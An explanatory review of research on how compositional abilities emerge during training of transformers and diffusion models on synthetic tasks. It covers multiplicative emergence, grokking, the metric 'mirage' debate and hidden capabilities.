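# How compositional abilities emerge during training: evidence from synthetic tasks

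## What the experiments test and the terms they use

Compositional generalization is correct performance on combinations of known parts that were absent from the training data. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether neural networks can do this. It matters in practice because no training set covers every combination a user may ask for. Since 2023, several groups have studied how the ability arises during training. They invent a small world whose parts and combinations they know completely. They then train a transformer (the kind of network behind language models) or a diffusion model (the kind behind many image generators) on some of the combinations, and test it on the rest at intervals during training.

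Suppose such a model is trained on images of red circles, blue circles and red triangles, each labelled with its colour and shape, and is then given the label for a blue triangle. The training data contain triangles and blue shapes, but no blue triangles. A model that had learned to change colour independently of shape could draw the right picture, but one that had only stored the images under their labels would have no image to return. Both would reproduce the training images equally well, so only a test on the missing combination can distinguish them.

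The example is a simplified version of the set-up in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023), where images vary in shape, colour and size, with two values for each. A concept class is a set of images that share chosen values, such as small blue triangles, and there are eight classes here. The concept distance between two classes is the number of values in which they differ, so a blue triangle is one step from a blue circle and two from a red circle of the same size. An image is in-distribution if it is drawn from the kinds of case in the training data, which includes a red circle in an unfamiliar spot on the canvas but not the blue triangle, which is out-of-distribution. Under the paper's formal definition, a model generalizes compositionally if it can produce a class that differs in at least one value from every training class. One such class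 is enough, so interpreting any result in this field requires knowing which classes the test left out.

An atomic ability is the ability to carry out one basic operation. For Okawa and colleagues, that means changing one concept, say from red to blue. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023) work with strings of symbols in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, where it means computing one function accurately.

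Each run generates thousands of pictures, so a probe judges whether a picture shows, for example, a blue triangle. A probe is a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's output or internal state. Okawa and colleagues use three probes, for shape, colour and size, and train them on the same images as the diffusion model, so a probe may confuse two concepts that always appear together in those images. Ramesh and colleagues use probes inside a transformer to find the layer at which the result of a function becomes readable.

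### How the two kinds of model learn

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or single symbols. Its attention layers let each position use information from earlier positions, and feed-forward layers then process the result at each position separately. At each position, the network outputs the probability of each token in the vocabulary coming next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. The loss, or cross-entropy, is the average over positions of −log *p*(next token | tokens so far). This term is zero at a position where the network gives the actual token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards 0. In each training step, an optimizer uses a batch of sequences to shift the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. To generate text, a program picks a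 token from the predicted probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again. In the experiments of Ramesh and colleagues, a sequence names several functions, lists six symbols and ends with the result of applying the functions to those symbols, so the network solves the problem by predicting the last tokens correctly.

A conditional diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, guided by a label. During training, a program adds random noise ε to an image at a randomly chosen level *t*. The network computes an estimate ε̂ of that noise from the noisy image *x*, the level *t* and the label *c*. The usual loss is the squared error ‖ε − ε̂(*x*, *t*, *c*)‖². When the noise is heavy, little of the original image is recognizable, and the label carries most of the usable information. Generation starts from pure noise. The network estimates the noise, the program subtracts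 part of it, and these two steps repeat many times with the same label until a clean image remains. In most public systems, the label is text that a separate language model has turned into numbers. Okawa and colleagues instead use a short tuple of zeros and ones, because a language model that failed to keep colour and shape apart could cause errors that do not come from the image generator.

### Why researchers invent the data

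Outsiders usually don't know what a large commercial model's training data contained. Ramesh and colleagues show ChatGPT correctly answering prompts that chain sums, squares and cubes, but failing on another prompt of the same kind. They argue that the successful prompts are unlikely to have appeared in the training data, but they can't check, and the answers alone don't show whether the model remembered or composed them. A failure is also hard to interpret, because a differently worded prompt might have produced the right answer.

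Image generators pose the same problem. Okawa and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion v2.1, a public text-to-image model, for animals in unusual colours. It produced lizards and goldfish in the requested colours, but for pandas it tended to tint the background or the lighting instead of the animal. They suspect that its training data showed pandas in only one colour. This is plausible, but the experiment provides no way to change the panda pictures in the training data and retrain the model.

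*Compositionality decomposed* (Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues, 2019) makes an older version of the argument. A network trained on natural language may fail a test of composition because its data gave it little reason to learn composition, or pass by using heuristics and memory, so neither result is strong evidence about its ability to compose. In an invented world, the experimenter has the full list of combinations, can remove one or make it rarer, and can retrain from scratch with everything else unchanged.

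Okawa and colleagues compare this approach to the use of mice and fruit flies in neuroscience, where researchers form hypotheses by studying a simple animal and then test them on the human brain. They note that findings in model animals do not transfer directly to human medicine, and that their own results should not be treated as conclusions about large generative models. A toy experiment can show that one kind of training data produces a certain behaviour in a particular small network, but finding out whether a large model behaves the same way requires a separate experiment on the large model.

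### Early testbeds

Researchers had built artificial tests of composition well before 2023. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, introduced SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands in simplified English that a network must translate into actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one word at a time and were then the standard tool for translation. They ran several experiments, each dividing the commands between training and test in a different way. When the division was random, the best network translated 99.8 percent of the test commands correctly. When the test commands required longer action sequences than any in training, the best score was 20.8 percent.

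In the hardest division, the training data contained "jump" only by itself, alongside the full range of commands for "walk", "run" and "look", and the test consisted of "jump twice" and every other combination with "jump". The best network got 1.2 percent right. When Lake and Baroni instead made "turn left" the command that appeared only by itself in training, the best network reached 90.3 percent. They trace the difference to the outputs. The left-turn action also occurs in commands such as "walk left", so the network had been trained on it in many contexts, whereas the jump action occurred in only one. With 32 different combined "jump" commands added to the training data, accuracy on the remaining ones rose to 88.4 percent. Whether the same architecture appears to compose can therefore depend on how the data are divided.

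These scores come from networks of that period. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) reports that a convolutional network, which processes neighbouring words together, reached 69.2 percent on the "jump" division with no special preparation.

Table-lookup tasks simplify the problem further. In *Memorize or generalize?* (Liška, Kruszewski and Baroni, 2018), each atomic task is an arbitrary table that maps every three-bit string to another. If table g turns 000 into 010 and table c turns 010 into 101, then applying g and then c turns 000 into 101. Learning one table takes only rote memory, so all the difficulty lies in working out how the tables combine, as *Learning compositionally through attentive guidance* (2018) points out. Liška and colleagues trained 50,000 small recurrent networks on eight tables and their 64 pairwise combinations,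 withholding two of the eight possible inputs for each combination. Only about 2 percent of the networks got more than 80 percent of the withheld cases right. This was a mild test, because every pair of tables had appeared in training with other inputs. In a separate experiment, they supervised a network's internal states directly, and it reached 96 percent accuracy across single tables and pairs. A recurrent network can therefore hold a compositional solution in its weights, although ordinary training seldom produced one.

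Ramesh and colleagues later built a similar function task for transformers. It has 3,125 or about 4 million possible compositions, depending on the set-up, compared with the 128 they count in the earlier table-lookup work.

By 2019 the word "compositional" had several meanings, and Hupkes and colleagues separated five of them, each with its own test. They tested whether a model recombines known parts in new pairs, handles sequences longer than those in training, treats synonyms alike, works out the inner parts of an expression before the outer ones, and applies a rule even where the data contain an exception. Their artificial language, PCFG SET, describes operations on strings. The expression "append swap F G H , repeat I J" means H G F I J I J. A transformer correctly answered 92 percent of an ordinary random test, 72 percent of expressions containing any of four function pairs absent from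 training, and 50 percent of expressions longer than those in training. A recurrent network scored 79, 53 and 30 percent on the same tests. Most of the toy studies since 2023 concern the first meaning, the recombination of known parts.

### The claim of 2022

Interest in the subject grew when a related question arose about large language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' performance would not have predicted it. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the scores of GPT-3 models stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations, which corresponds to the 13-billion-parameter model. On a test of whether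 a word has the same meaning in two sentences, PaLM did better than chance at 540 billion parameters, while GPT-3 and Chinchilla did not, even at their largest sizes.

Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they had few explanations. One was that a task with several successive steps may need a network with enough layers to carry them out. They also warned that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress. Others soon developed this objection, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

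Later work has also questioned the sample of models behind the curves. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025, since extended) describes a 2025 analysis by Sun and Wang of two collections, with 1,186 and 4,569 models. Across twelve benchmarks, Sun and Wang found no sharp transition with size, only gradual and sometimes wavy curves. The survey also describes a 2026 experiment in which Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 small transformers at each size, identical except for their random starting points. Near the critical size, the runs fell into two groups, one that failed and one that succeeded, and the share of successes rose smoothly with size. A curve with a single run per size can therefore show a jump even when the probability of success rises smoothly. This applies to toy experiments as much as to large models, and toy models take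 little enough compute to train many times.

### Steps, data and size

A gain is "sudden" with respect to a particular variable on the horizontal axis, and writers on emergence often switch between variables. An experimenter can follow one network through its training steps, train many networks of equal size on different amounts of data, or train many networks of different sizes. Wei and colleagues used the last approach. Each point on their curves is a separate finished model, plotted against training compute or number of parameters. Compute and parameter count grew together in most of the model families they studied, so their plots cannot separate the effects of the two. They did not plot performance against the amount of data because many families used the same number of training examples at every size.

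The axes are connected. Du and colleagues, in work that Berti and colleagues summarize, tested models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters at many points during training. On several benchmarks, scores stayed near chance until the training loss fell below a certain value, which was about the same for all three sizes. Using a larger model and training a smaller one for longer would then be two ways to reach a low loss. However, the study covered a limited range of sizes, and a link between loss and ability observed in ordinary training may not hold if the data change.

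Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a model has fitted its training data. Power, Burda and colleagues introduced the term in *Grokking* (2022). They trained a two-layer transformer on half of all the equations for division modulo 97. Within 1,000 steps it answered the training equations almost perfectly. It showed very little sign of generalizing to the other half until 100,000 steps, and it needed close to a million to answer those almost perfectly too. The delay was shorter with larger training sets. In a related task, when about a quarter to a third of the equations were used for training, removing one percent of the training data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 percent.

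That experiment depended on repeating the same training examples. Half of the division table is about 4,650 equations, so a million steps at the usual batch size of 512 amount to roughly 110,000 passes over them. An experimenter with a synthetic generator can also draw fresh examples at every step. The amount of data then grows with the number of steps, the network has no fixed set to memorize, and its performance on training examples can differ little from its performance on new examples of the same kind. The network may still succeed late, or never, on combinations that the generator doesn't produce. Okawa and colleagues repeat a fixed set of 5,000 images and liken late success on new combinations to grokking. The resemblance is partial, because Power and colleagues held back a random half of the same table, which is an in-distribution test, while Okawa and colleagues held back whole concept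 classes.

Language models usually train in roughly a single pass over their data. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that delayed generalization occurs there too, at different times for different groups of data. Developers do repeat some data, and *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) cites SmolLM2, a small language model whose gains levelled off early when its developers repeated the mathematics data for around ten passes. The delay also depends on how the network is set up. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) linked it to the overall size of the network's weights, and used that link to produce grokking on images, language and molecules and to remove it from the arithmetic tasks where it had first appeared.

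## Compositional ability as a product of its parts in a diffusion model

Okawa and colleagues arrange their eight concept classes as the corners of a cube, which they call a concept graph. Each edge joins two classes that differ in exactly one of shape, colour or size. The concept distance between two classes is therefore the number of edges on the shortest path between them.

Each training image is 28 by 28 pixels and shows one object on a blank background: a large red circle, a large red triangle, a large blue circle or a small red circle. The paper gives conflicting colours for the small circles, but red is the colour that fits its statements that red was the majority colour and that one class lay two steps from all the training data. Four classes are the minimum because each concept has to change at least once while the others stay fixed. Of the classes absent from training, the large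 blue triangle, the small blue circle and the small red triangle are one step from a training class, and the small blue triangle is two steps away.

After each epoch (one pass through the 5,000 images), Okawa and colleagues generated 50 images for every class and ran the shape, colour and size probes on them. They scored each class by multiplying the probabilities that the three probes gave to the requested values. In the appendix, the score is instead the share of the 50 images that all three probes classify correctly. Guessing on each concept would give 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125. The probes made no mistakes on test images from the original dataset.

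### The order in which the classes appear

The model drew roughly correct shapes and sizes by about epoch 4, but until about epoch 10 its objects tended to be red whatever colour the label specified. Around epoch 20 it began to produce blue objects for the withheld classes one step from the training data, and around epoch 40 it produced small blue triangles. The score for small blue triangles stayed low for most of the run, then rose quickly, well after the model had fitted its training images.

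The same order, from near classes to distant ones, appeared when they added a fourth concept (a white or black background) and when they removed the network's global attention layers. This order isn't a general law of composition, though, since some of Ramesh and colleagues' transformers handled longer function sequences before shorter ones.

Okawa and colleagues connect the delay in learning colour with the scarcity of blue in the training data. If the four classes were equally common, scarcity alone can't explain the delay, because blue objects, triangles and small objects would each make up a quarter of the images. Yet the network learned rough shapes and sizes early and colour late. The concepts must then also differ in how easily the network learns them, a question that later work on hidden capabilities took further. For small red triangles, however, shape rather than colour kept the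 score low.

### The multiplicative hypothesis

A picture of a small blue triangle needs the right shape, colour and size together, so a low score on any one of them keeps the product of the three scores low. If shape and size are at 1 and colour rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the product rises from 0.1 to 0.9, while the average rises only from 0.7 to about 0.97. Okawa and colleagues plot both scores for the small blue triangle. The average climbs smoothly, which they call deceptive, while the product shows a sudden gain. They propose that the same effect partly explains sudden gains in large neural networks, because many of their tasks need several abilities at once.

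When the shape and size scores are already near 1, the product is almost equal to the colour score, so a sudden rise in the product comes from a sudden rise in the colour score. Multiplication explains why the model couldn't generate the small blue triangle until it had learned colour, the slowest concept, but not why it learned colour late and then quickly.

Okawa and colleagues add a toy model in which no single ability is slower than the rest. Suppose a task needs *n* atomic abilities, and at each training step the network learns each missing one with probability *p*. The chance that it still lacks a given ability after *t* steps is (1 − *p*)ᵗ, so the chance that it has learned the ability is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ. If the abilities are independent, the chance of having all of them is

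*P* = (1 − (1 − *p*)ᵗ)ⁿ

Setting *P* equal to a threshold *q* and solving for *t* gives the critical time, rounded up to a whole step:

*t* = log(1 − *q*^(1/*n*)) / log(1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and a threshold of 90 percent, the critical time is 22 steps for one ability, 29 for two, 35 for four and 42 for eight. Each doubling adds between six and seven steps, so the critical time grows logarithmically with the number of abilities, while the number of possible combinations grows much faster. Okawa and colleagues therefore expect an "explosion of capabilities" in a model that keeps learning atomic abilities.

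They also describe the learning curves for larger *n* as much sharper. Whether this is right depends on how one draws the time axis, as the times at which *P* passes 10 and 90 percent show (before rounding, with *p* = 0.1):

| Abilities needed | 10 percent at step | 90 percent at step | Steps between | Ratio of the two times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 21.9 | 20.9 | 21.9 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 28.2 | 24.6 | 7.8 |
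| 4 | 7.8 | 34.6 | 26.8 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 13.2 | 41.2 | 28.0 | 3.1 |

On an ordinary time axis, the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes about 21 steps for a single ability and 28 for a combination of eight, and it levels off at about 29 for very large *n*. The single ability also has the largest gain in any one step, ten percentage points in the first, while the combination of eight never gains more than about four. The order reverses on a logarithmic axis, which shows equal ratios as equal distances. The single ability needs 22 times as much training to reach 90 percent as to reach 10 percent, while the combination of eight needs three times as much. The toy model therefore predicts that compositions emerge later than single abilities, but more steeply only on a logarithmic time axis.

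This result depends partly on the coin tossing, in which a single ability improves fastest at the very start. If each ability instead followed a symmetrical S-shaped (logistic) curve, the combination of eight would complete its rise in about three quarters of the time one ability takes, even on an ordinary axis. Multiplication can therefore sharpen a curve, but only modestly and if the individual curves have the right shape.

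The model also assumes that the network learns each ability independently and never forgets one. The diffusion experiment fits the independence assumption badly. Blue became available some 20 epochs later for small triangles than for the classes one step away. If making an object blue were one ability that the network acquires once, this should have happened at about the same time for all the withheld classes. The delay suggests that the network's handling of colour still depended on shape and size. A trained network also lost some of its earlier abilities when Okawa and colleagues later fine-tuned it on new classes.

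### A parallel argument for language models

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, reach a related conclusion without modelling the training process. They assume that understanding any piece of text takes a fixed number of skills, drawn at random from a very large set. They define competence on a skill as the share of test questions that a model answers correctly in texts requiring that skill, and competence on a pair of skills as the same share in texts requiring both. They also assume that mistakes on these questions closely track the model's excess loss, which is its prediction loss above the minimum that any model must have because language is unpredictable.

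Their argument then works by grouping texts. Suppose a model makes mistakes on 5 percent of texts. If we pair the texts at random, at most 10 percent of the pairs contain a mistake. Under the published scaling law they use, ten times more parameters and data roughly halve the excess loss, which brings the limit for pairs back down to 5 percent. The theory's guarantee for single skills in the smaller model then holds for pairs of skills in the larger one. Another tenfold increase extends it to sets of four.

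With 10,000 skills there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ possible sets of four, far too many for a training set to contain. Arora and Goyal conclude that a model competent on even a tenth of these sets must have learned combinations that were absent from its training data. But their test texts come from the same distribution as the training texts, and they say that their notion of competence doesn't cover a change of distribution. Okawa and colleagues set a harder test by removing whole classes from the training data.

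In both accounts, a task with more parts requires a lower error on each part, but the accounts differ in how hard it is to lower that error. In the coin-tossing model, the chance of missing an ability shrinks by a constant factor at every step, so doubling the number of parts takes only a few extra steps. In Arora and Goyal's theory, the error falls as a power of model and data size, so doubling the number of parts requires a tenfold increase in both. A forecast of when compositions will appear therefore depends heavily on how fast the individual errors fall, which multiplication doesn't determine. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because most of the quick transitions in the literature appear on plots with a logarithmic scale, and the improvement is gradual otherwise.

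### The objection that the metric creates the jump

The apparent suddenness may come from the scoring, since a product can make gradual progress look sudden. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes this case for language models. If the average loss per token, ℓ, falls smoothly as models grow, the probability of getting one token right, exp(−ℓ), rises smoothly. When an answer has *L* tokens and all of them must be right, the probability of success is the product of *L* such probabilities, or about exp(−*L*ℓ). Plotted against the logarithm of model size, this stays near zero and then rises sharply. The expected number of wrong tokens, about *L*(1 − exp(−ℓ)), falls gradually.

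The formula for *L* tokens has the same form as the product of three concepts. If shape, colour and size each have a score of 0.8, the average is 0.8 and the product is 0.512. Raising all three scores to 1 therefore increases the average by 0.2 and the product by 0.488, for the same change in the images. Okawa and colleagues cite the mirage paper as concurrent work with similar claims. The two groups agree on the arithmetic, but Okawa and colleagues consider the average misleading, while Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the illusion to the all-or-nothing score.

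Multiplying the accuracies of the individual concepts is an approximation because it assumes that errors are independent. If each of three concepts is right in 80 percent of images, multiplying gives 51.2 percent for the share with all three right. The actual share could be anything from 40 percent, if no image has more than one error, to 80 percent, if the errors all fall in the same images. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise admit that errors on successive tokens aren't independent, but defend the formula because it reproduces the shape of the published curves.

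They tested the argument on the GPT-3 family. In two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, accuracy on answers of four or five digits jumped with model size. When they rescored the same outputs by the number of token edits needed to correct them, the curve became smooth. They also generated many more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance, so the apparent zeros came partly from small test sets. More than 92 percent of a collection of claimed emergent abilities on BIG-bench, a large set of tasks for language models, appeared under just two metrics. One gives credit only if the output matches the target exactly, and the other only if the correct option gets the highest probability. They also created jumps in an image network's results by counting reconstructions as successes only if the error fell below a chosen cutoff. They conclude that some reported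 emergent abilities appear to be artefacts, but they don't rule out emergent abilities in language models.

Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024), in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, reply that a smooth metric may measure the wrong thing. For example, the sum of 10 and 11 is 21. The answers 22 and 11 each have one digit that is off by 1, so a score based on digits rates them equally, even though 22 misses the true answer by 1 and 11 misses it by 10. A model could therefore improve on such a score without getting better at addition. This is a fair criticism of token edit distance, but it doesn't show that exact match is the right measure of progress, and a smooth score that accounted for place value might still remove the jump.

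For images, the choice of measure depends on the purpose. The product describes how useful the output is, since a small red triangle does not partly satisfy someone who asked for a small blue one. Following the three concepts separately is better for forecasting the ability. Colour also varied continuously in the training images, so a probe that sorts images into only "red" or "blue" could make a gradual shift in hue look like a sudden change. Tracking the hue itself through training would show whether the change was gradual or sudden.

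### Evidence from continuous measures

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested whether their loss threshold, above which models do no better than chance, disappears under continuous scoring. The threshold was about 2.2 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on its Chinese counterpart, C-Eval. It remained when they scored the probability of the correct option instead of marking answers right or wrong. It also remained under the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. However, the Brier score was already improving while the loss was still above the threshold.

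Du and colleagues argue that such an improvement need not mean progress on the task. A simple calculation supports this. With four options, a model that puts all its probability on a random option has an average Brier score of 1.5, while a model that gives each option a quarter of the probability scores 0.75, although it is no better at picking the answer. Schaeffer and colleagues based part of their mirage argument on the Brier score, using it to show that jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappear, but some of that smooth improvement may have come from less overconfident guessing. Still, Du and colleagues found evidence of a late start rather than a jump, since performance climbed gradually after the threshold.

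Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested whether the metric also causes the division of identical training runs into successes and failures. They trained transformers on additions of up to 35 digits, tested them on 40 digits, and replaced exact match with the highest loss on any token of the answer. The runs still formed two clusters. This measure is continuous, but like the product, it gives the whole answer a bad score if one token is bad.

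Their second test doesn't have that weakness. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small public language model, reset its last attention layer and output layer with 80 random seeds, and continued training on news text mixed with 10 percent MMLU questions. One group of models stayed near zero accuracy because they didn't answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other reached at least the 25 percent expected from guessing. The ordinary loss on the answers also fell into two groups, and a statistical test showed that this split was unlikely to be chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the abrupt differences between single models are real. In the coin-tossing model, too, an ability is either present or absent in any one run, and the smooth curve describes the average over many runs.

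Recent work has not settled the dispute. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous breaks in several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, and presents them as evidence of a real reorganization. The breaks show that something changed in the models, but word length is little indication of whether a model can do a particular task. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) concludes from the results of Du and colleagues that the issue is what a score means for mastery of the task, as well as the score's mathematical form. Sun and Wang, by contrast, found only gradual gains.

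*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, recommends checking the metric first in any claim of emergence. It considers the claim stronger if the result also holds across different test cases and prompts and a mechanism explains it. The formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern, nearly meets this standard. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), they appear in a narrow window of training, along with a sharp gain in the use of context and a small bump in the loss, and changing the architecture changes when the gain occurs. The review adds that nearly all work linking internal changes to new behaviour analyses models after the fact, so nobody has yet shown that these changes can reliably predict a jump.

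The small blue triangle is a mixed case by these standards. Its jump largely disappears if one averages the scores for the three concepts instead of multiplying them, but the colour probe alone still shows a late rise.

### Changing the training data

The choice of metric matters less when experiments compare different training sets using the same score. In one such experiment, Okawa and colleagues varied the number of images of a single class from 0 to 300. About 10 images of large blue circles were enough for the model to start quickly learning how to change colour. With large red triangles, the ability to change shape appeared only after the number of images passed a clear threshold. The model needed more examples to generate the withheld classes than the training classes, so it could reproduce a kind of image before it could use the same concept in new combinations.

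The researchers see a possible use in safety. Developers often remove harmful images from training data but can't find every one, and if an ability needs a minimum number of examples, an imperfect filter may be enough. The experiment is only mildly encouraging, because ten images are very few and the required number differed between two simple concepts, so a developer couldn't assume a safe level for a new one. The evidence is more direct for language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the Deep Ignorance project, in which O'Brien and colleagues filtered text related to biological hazards out of the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge, which was also difficult to add by fine-tuning. The review leaves open whether filtering stays effective and affordable for the largest models.

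In another experiment, the model trained on classes that are harder to separate: large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles. Every small object in training was a triangle. When given the label for a small red circle or a small blue circle, the model drew small triangles. The training images fit the intended rule, that the shape part of the label determines the shape. They fit another rule equally well, that an object is a triangle if its label specifies a triangle or a small size. The failure therefore reflects the training set as much as the network.

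Okawa and colleagues then tried to repair the model by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on new data. They added large blue triangles, small red circles or small blue circles, and used a learning rate as high as in the original training. After fine-tuning on large blue triangles, which contain no new information about small circles, the model still drew triangles in place of small circles. Adding either kind of small circle instead overwrote existing abilities, including the colour and shape of large blue triangles. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning is generally insufficient to correct such a bias. This conclusion is broad for a few attempts on one small model, and it doesn't cover retraining on a balanced mixture of old and new classes.

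Extra runs in the appendix suggest that concept distance alone does not determine generalization. Okawa and colleagues mirrored the cube of training classes, which swaps the two values of a concept but leaves every distance unchanged. The model trained on one mirrored version of the difficult layout produced correct images for all eight classes, while the model trained on one mirrored version of the original, favourable layout failed, again drawing triangles in place of small circles. The network seems to have been biased towards drawing small objects as triangles, and whether this affected its images depended on which examples the training data contained. Okawa and colleagues call concept distance only a null model, because it counts every change of value as equal.

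Finally, they looked for the same order of learning in photographs. They trained a model on 15,000 faces from the public CelebA dataset, reduced to 48 by 48 pixels, with gender, smiling and hair colour as the three concepts. Scores generally rose first for the classes at distance 1 and then for the class at distance 2. One class at distance 1 was an exception, improving before the training classes did, which they attribute to the gender imbalance in the data. Women were more common in the training images, and the model learned to draw them sooner than men. The delay for men grew with concept distance.

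The measurements for faces are rougher than those for the geometric shapes. The classifiers that judged the faces were 96 percent accurate for gender, 86 percent for smiling and 95 percent for hair colour. If their errors were independent, even perfect pictures would be judged correct on all three attributes only about 78 percent of the time. Some classes did not reach full accuracy, which Okawa and colleagues attribute to limited training time, and they claim only that their findings partly extend to faces. The face results support the view that the model tends to learn distant and rare combinations late, but they are too noisy to test whether the abilities combine by multiplication.

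## Abilities a model has before prompts can elicit them

In the diffusion experiment of Okawa and colleagues, the network learned colour well after shape and size, and the rarity of blue could not fully explain the delay. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, used the same kind of synthetic images and found that a network learns a concept sooner if changing that concept alters the images more. They also found a period in training when the network generated the wrong image from the ordinary label for an unseen combination, but could already generate the right one from a manipulated label. They call an ability in this state a hidden capability.

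### Concept space and concept signal

Concept space has one axis for each concept, so each point in it is a combination of concept values. The data-generating process, *G*, is a program that turns a point *z* into an image *G*(*z*). The process is invertible, so the image determines the concept values. The network receives a label that may omit some of these values. In the main experiment, the label gave a circle's size as one number and its colour as three, for red, green and blue. The circle's position and the background also varied, but the label did not include them.

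The concept signal of concept *i* is |∂*G*(*z*)/∂*zᵢ*|, the size of the derivative of the data-generating process with respect to that concept. It measures how much the pixels change when one concept changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Park and colleagues controlled it by changing the contrast between classes. For a strong colour signal, they used an average red of (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and an average blue of (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), so going from red to blue shifts two of the three channels by 0.8. For a weak one, they used (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), which reduces the shift to 0.2. They strengthened the size signal by widening the gap between the diameters of large and small circles.

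Each network trained for 20,000 steps on 2,048 generated images each of large red, large blue and small red circles. The training data contained no small blue circles. Learning speed here means the inverse of the number of steps needed to reach 80 percent accuracy, so a network that needs 4,000 steps learns twice as fast as one that needs 8,000. Networks learned colour faster when red and blue contrasted more, and learned size faster when the diameters differed more.

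This suggests that colour may have come late in the earlier experiment because it altered the pixels less than shape and size did. When Park and colleagues added background colour as a third concept, changing one concept's signal mainly affected how fast the model learned that concept, but it also affected how fast the model learned the other two. This is further evidence against the independence that the multiplicative account assumes.

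### The detour of an unseen label

Park and colleagues tracked a network through training using checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at intervals. At each checkpoint, they generated 32 images for a label and used a classifier to identify their colour and size. They averaged the results over five training runs to get one point in concept space per checkpoint, then joined the points into a path.

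Given the label "small blue circle", the network first drew large blue circles if colour had the stronger signal, and small red ones if size did. Park and colleagues call this concept memorization, meaning that the network responds to an unseen label with the training class that matches it on the concept with the strongest signal. Later in training, the network's path turned sharply towards small blue circles. The turn was hard to see in the loss or in the accuracy on small blue circles, which is the main argument Park and colleagues give for plotting the concepts separately.

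They model the path as the motion of a point that slides downhill on a surface whose lowest point moves. Let *z*ₛ be the concept with the stronger signal and *z*_w the one with the weaker signal, with 1 standing for the requested value and 0 for the other value. The height of the surface is

*L* = (*a*/2)(1 − *z*ₛ)² + (1/2*a*)(*d*(*t* − *t̂*) − *z*_w)²

Here *d* is a sigmoid, a function that climbs from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, *t̂* is the time at which the network learns the weaker concept, and *a* depends on the difference between the two signals. (The published formula attaches the delay to the stronger concept, which conflicts with the explanation next to it. The version here follows the explanation.) Sliding downhill means

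d*z*ₛ/d*t* = *a*(1 − *z*ₛ) and d*z*_w/d*t* = (*d*(*t* − *t̂*) − *z*_w)/*a*

When *a* is above 1, the stronger concept moves quickly to its requested value. The weaker concept moves towards the wrong value until about time *t̂*, then slowly towards the right one. The simulated curves look much like the measured ones. But *t̂* is an input, so the equation reproduces the change of direction without explaining why or when it happens in the network.

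### Bringing the ability out early

Park and colleagues suspected that at the turn the network could already vary colour and size separately, but that the ordinary label did not trigger this ability. To test this, they took networks trained with the muted colours, where the label for blue was (0.4, 0.4, 0.6), and tried several ways of asking for a small blue circle.

Overprompting means exaggerating the colour in the label. The experiment used five versions of the label, from the ordinary (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.05, 0.05, 0.95), and the score was the highest accuracy among the five.

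In the latent intervention, they left the label alone and changed its embedding, the vector into which a small module converts the label before the image network uses it. They replaced the embedding *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *αh*_blue − *βh*_large

where *h*_blue is the part of *h* that points in the direction of a very blue label, and *h*_large is the part that points in the direction of a large circle. They searched over four values of *α* and four of *β*.

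They also put the embedding module from the end of training into earlier checkpoints, leaving the rest of each checkpoint unchanged. The table compares the results over five runs with different random starting points.

| Way of asking | First success with small blue circles | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label | About 8,000 steps | Some runs succeed and others fail |
| Overprompting | About 6,000 steps | All five runs |
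| Latent intervention | About 6,000 steps | All five runs |
| Embedding module from the end of training | About 6,000 steps where it works | Some runs |

The manipulated requests began to work at the same step that the path turned. Park and colleagues therefore divide learning into two stages. The network first becomes able to change colour and size independently, then learns to connect ordinary labels to that ability. The swapped module supports this division in some runs, where the image network evidently had the ability already and only the reading of the label was behind. The swap failed in other runs, and in their appendix Park and colleagues write only that the two roles "might" separate during training.

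They also tested classifier-free guidance, a standard way to make a diffusion model follow its label more closely. The program estimates the noise with and without the label, then exaggerates the difference. Guidance improved the small blue circles only after the turn, and the turn remained sharp however strong the guidance was.

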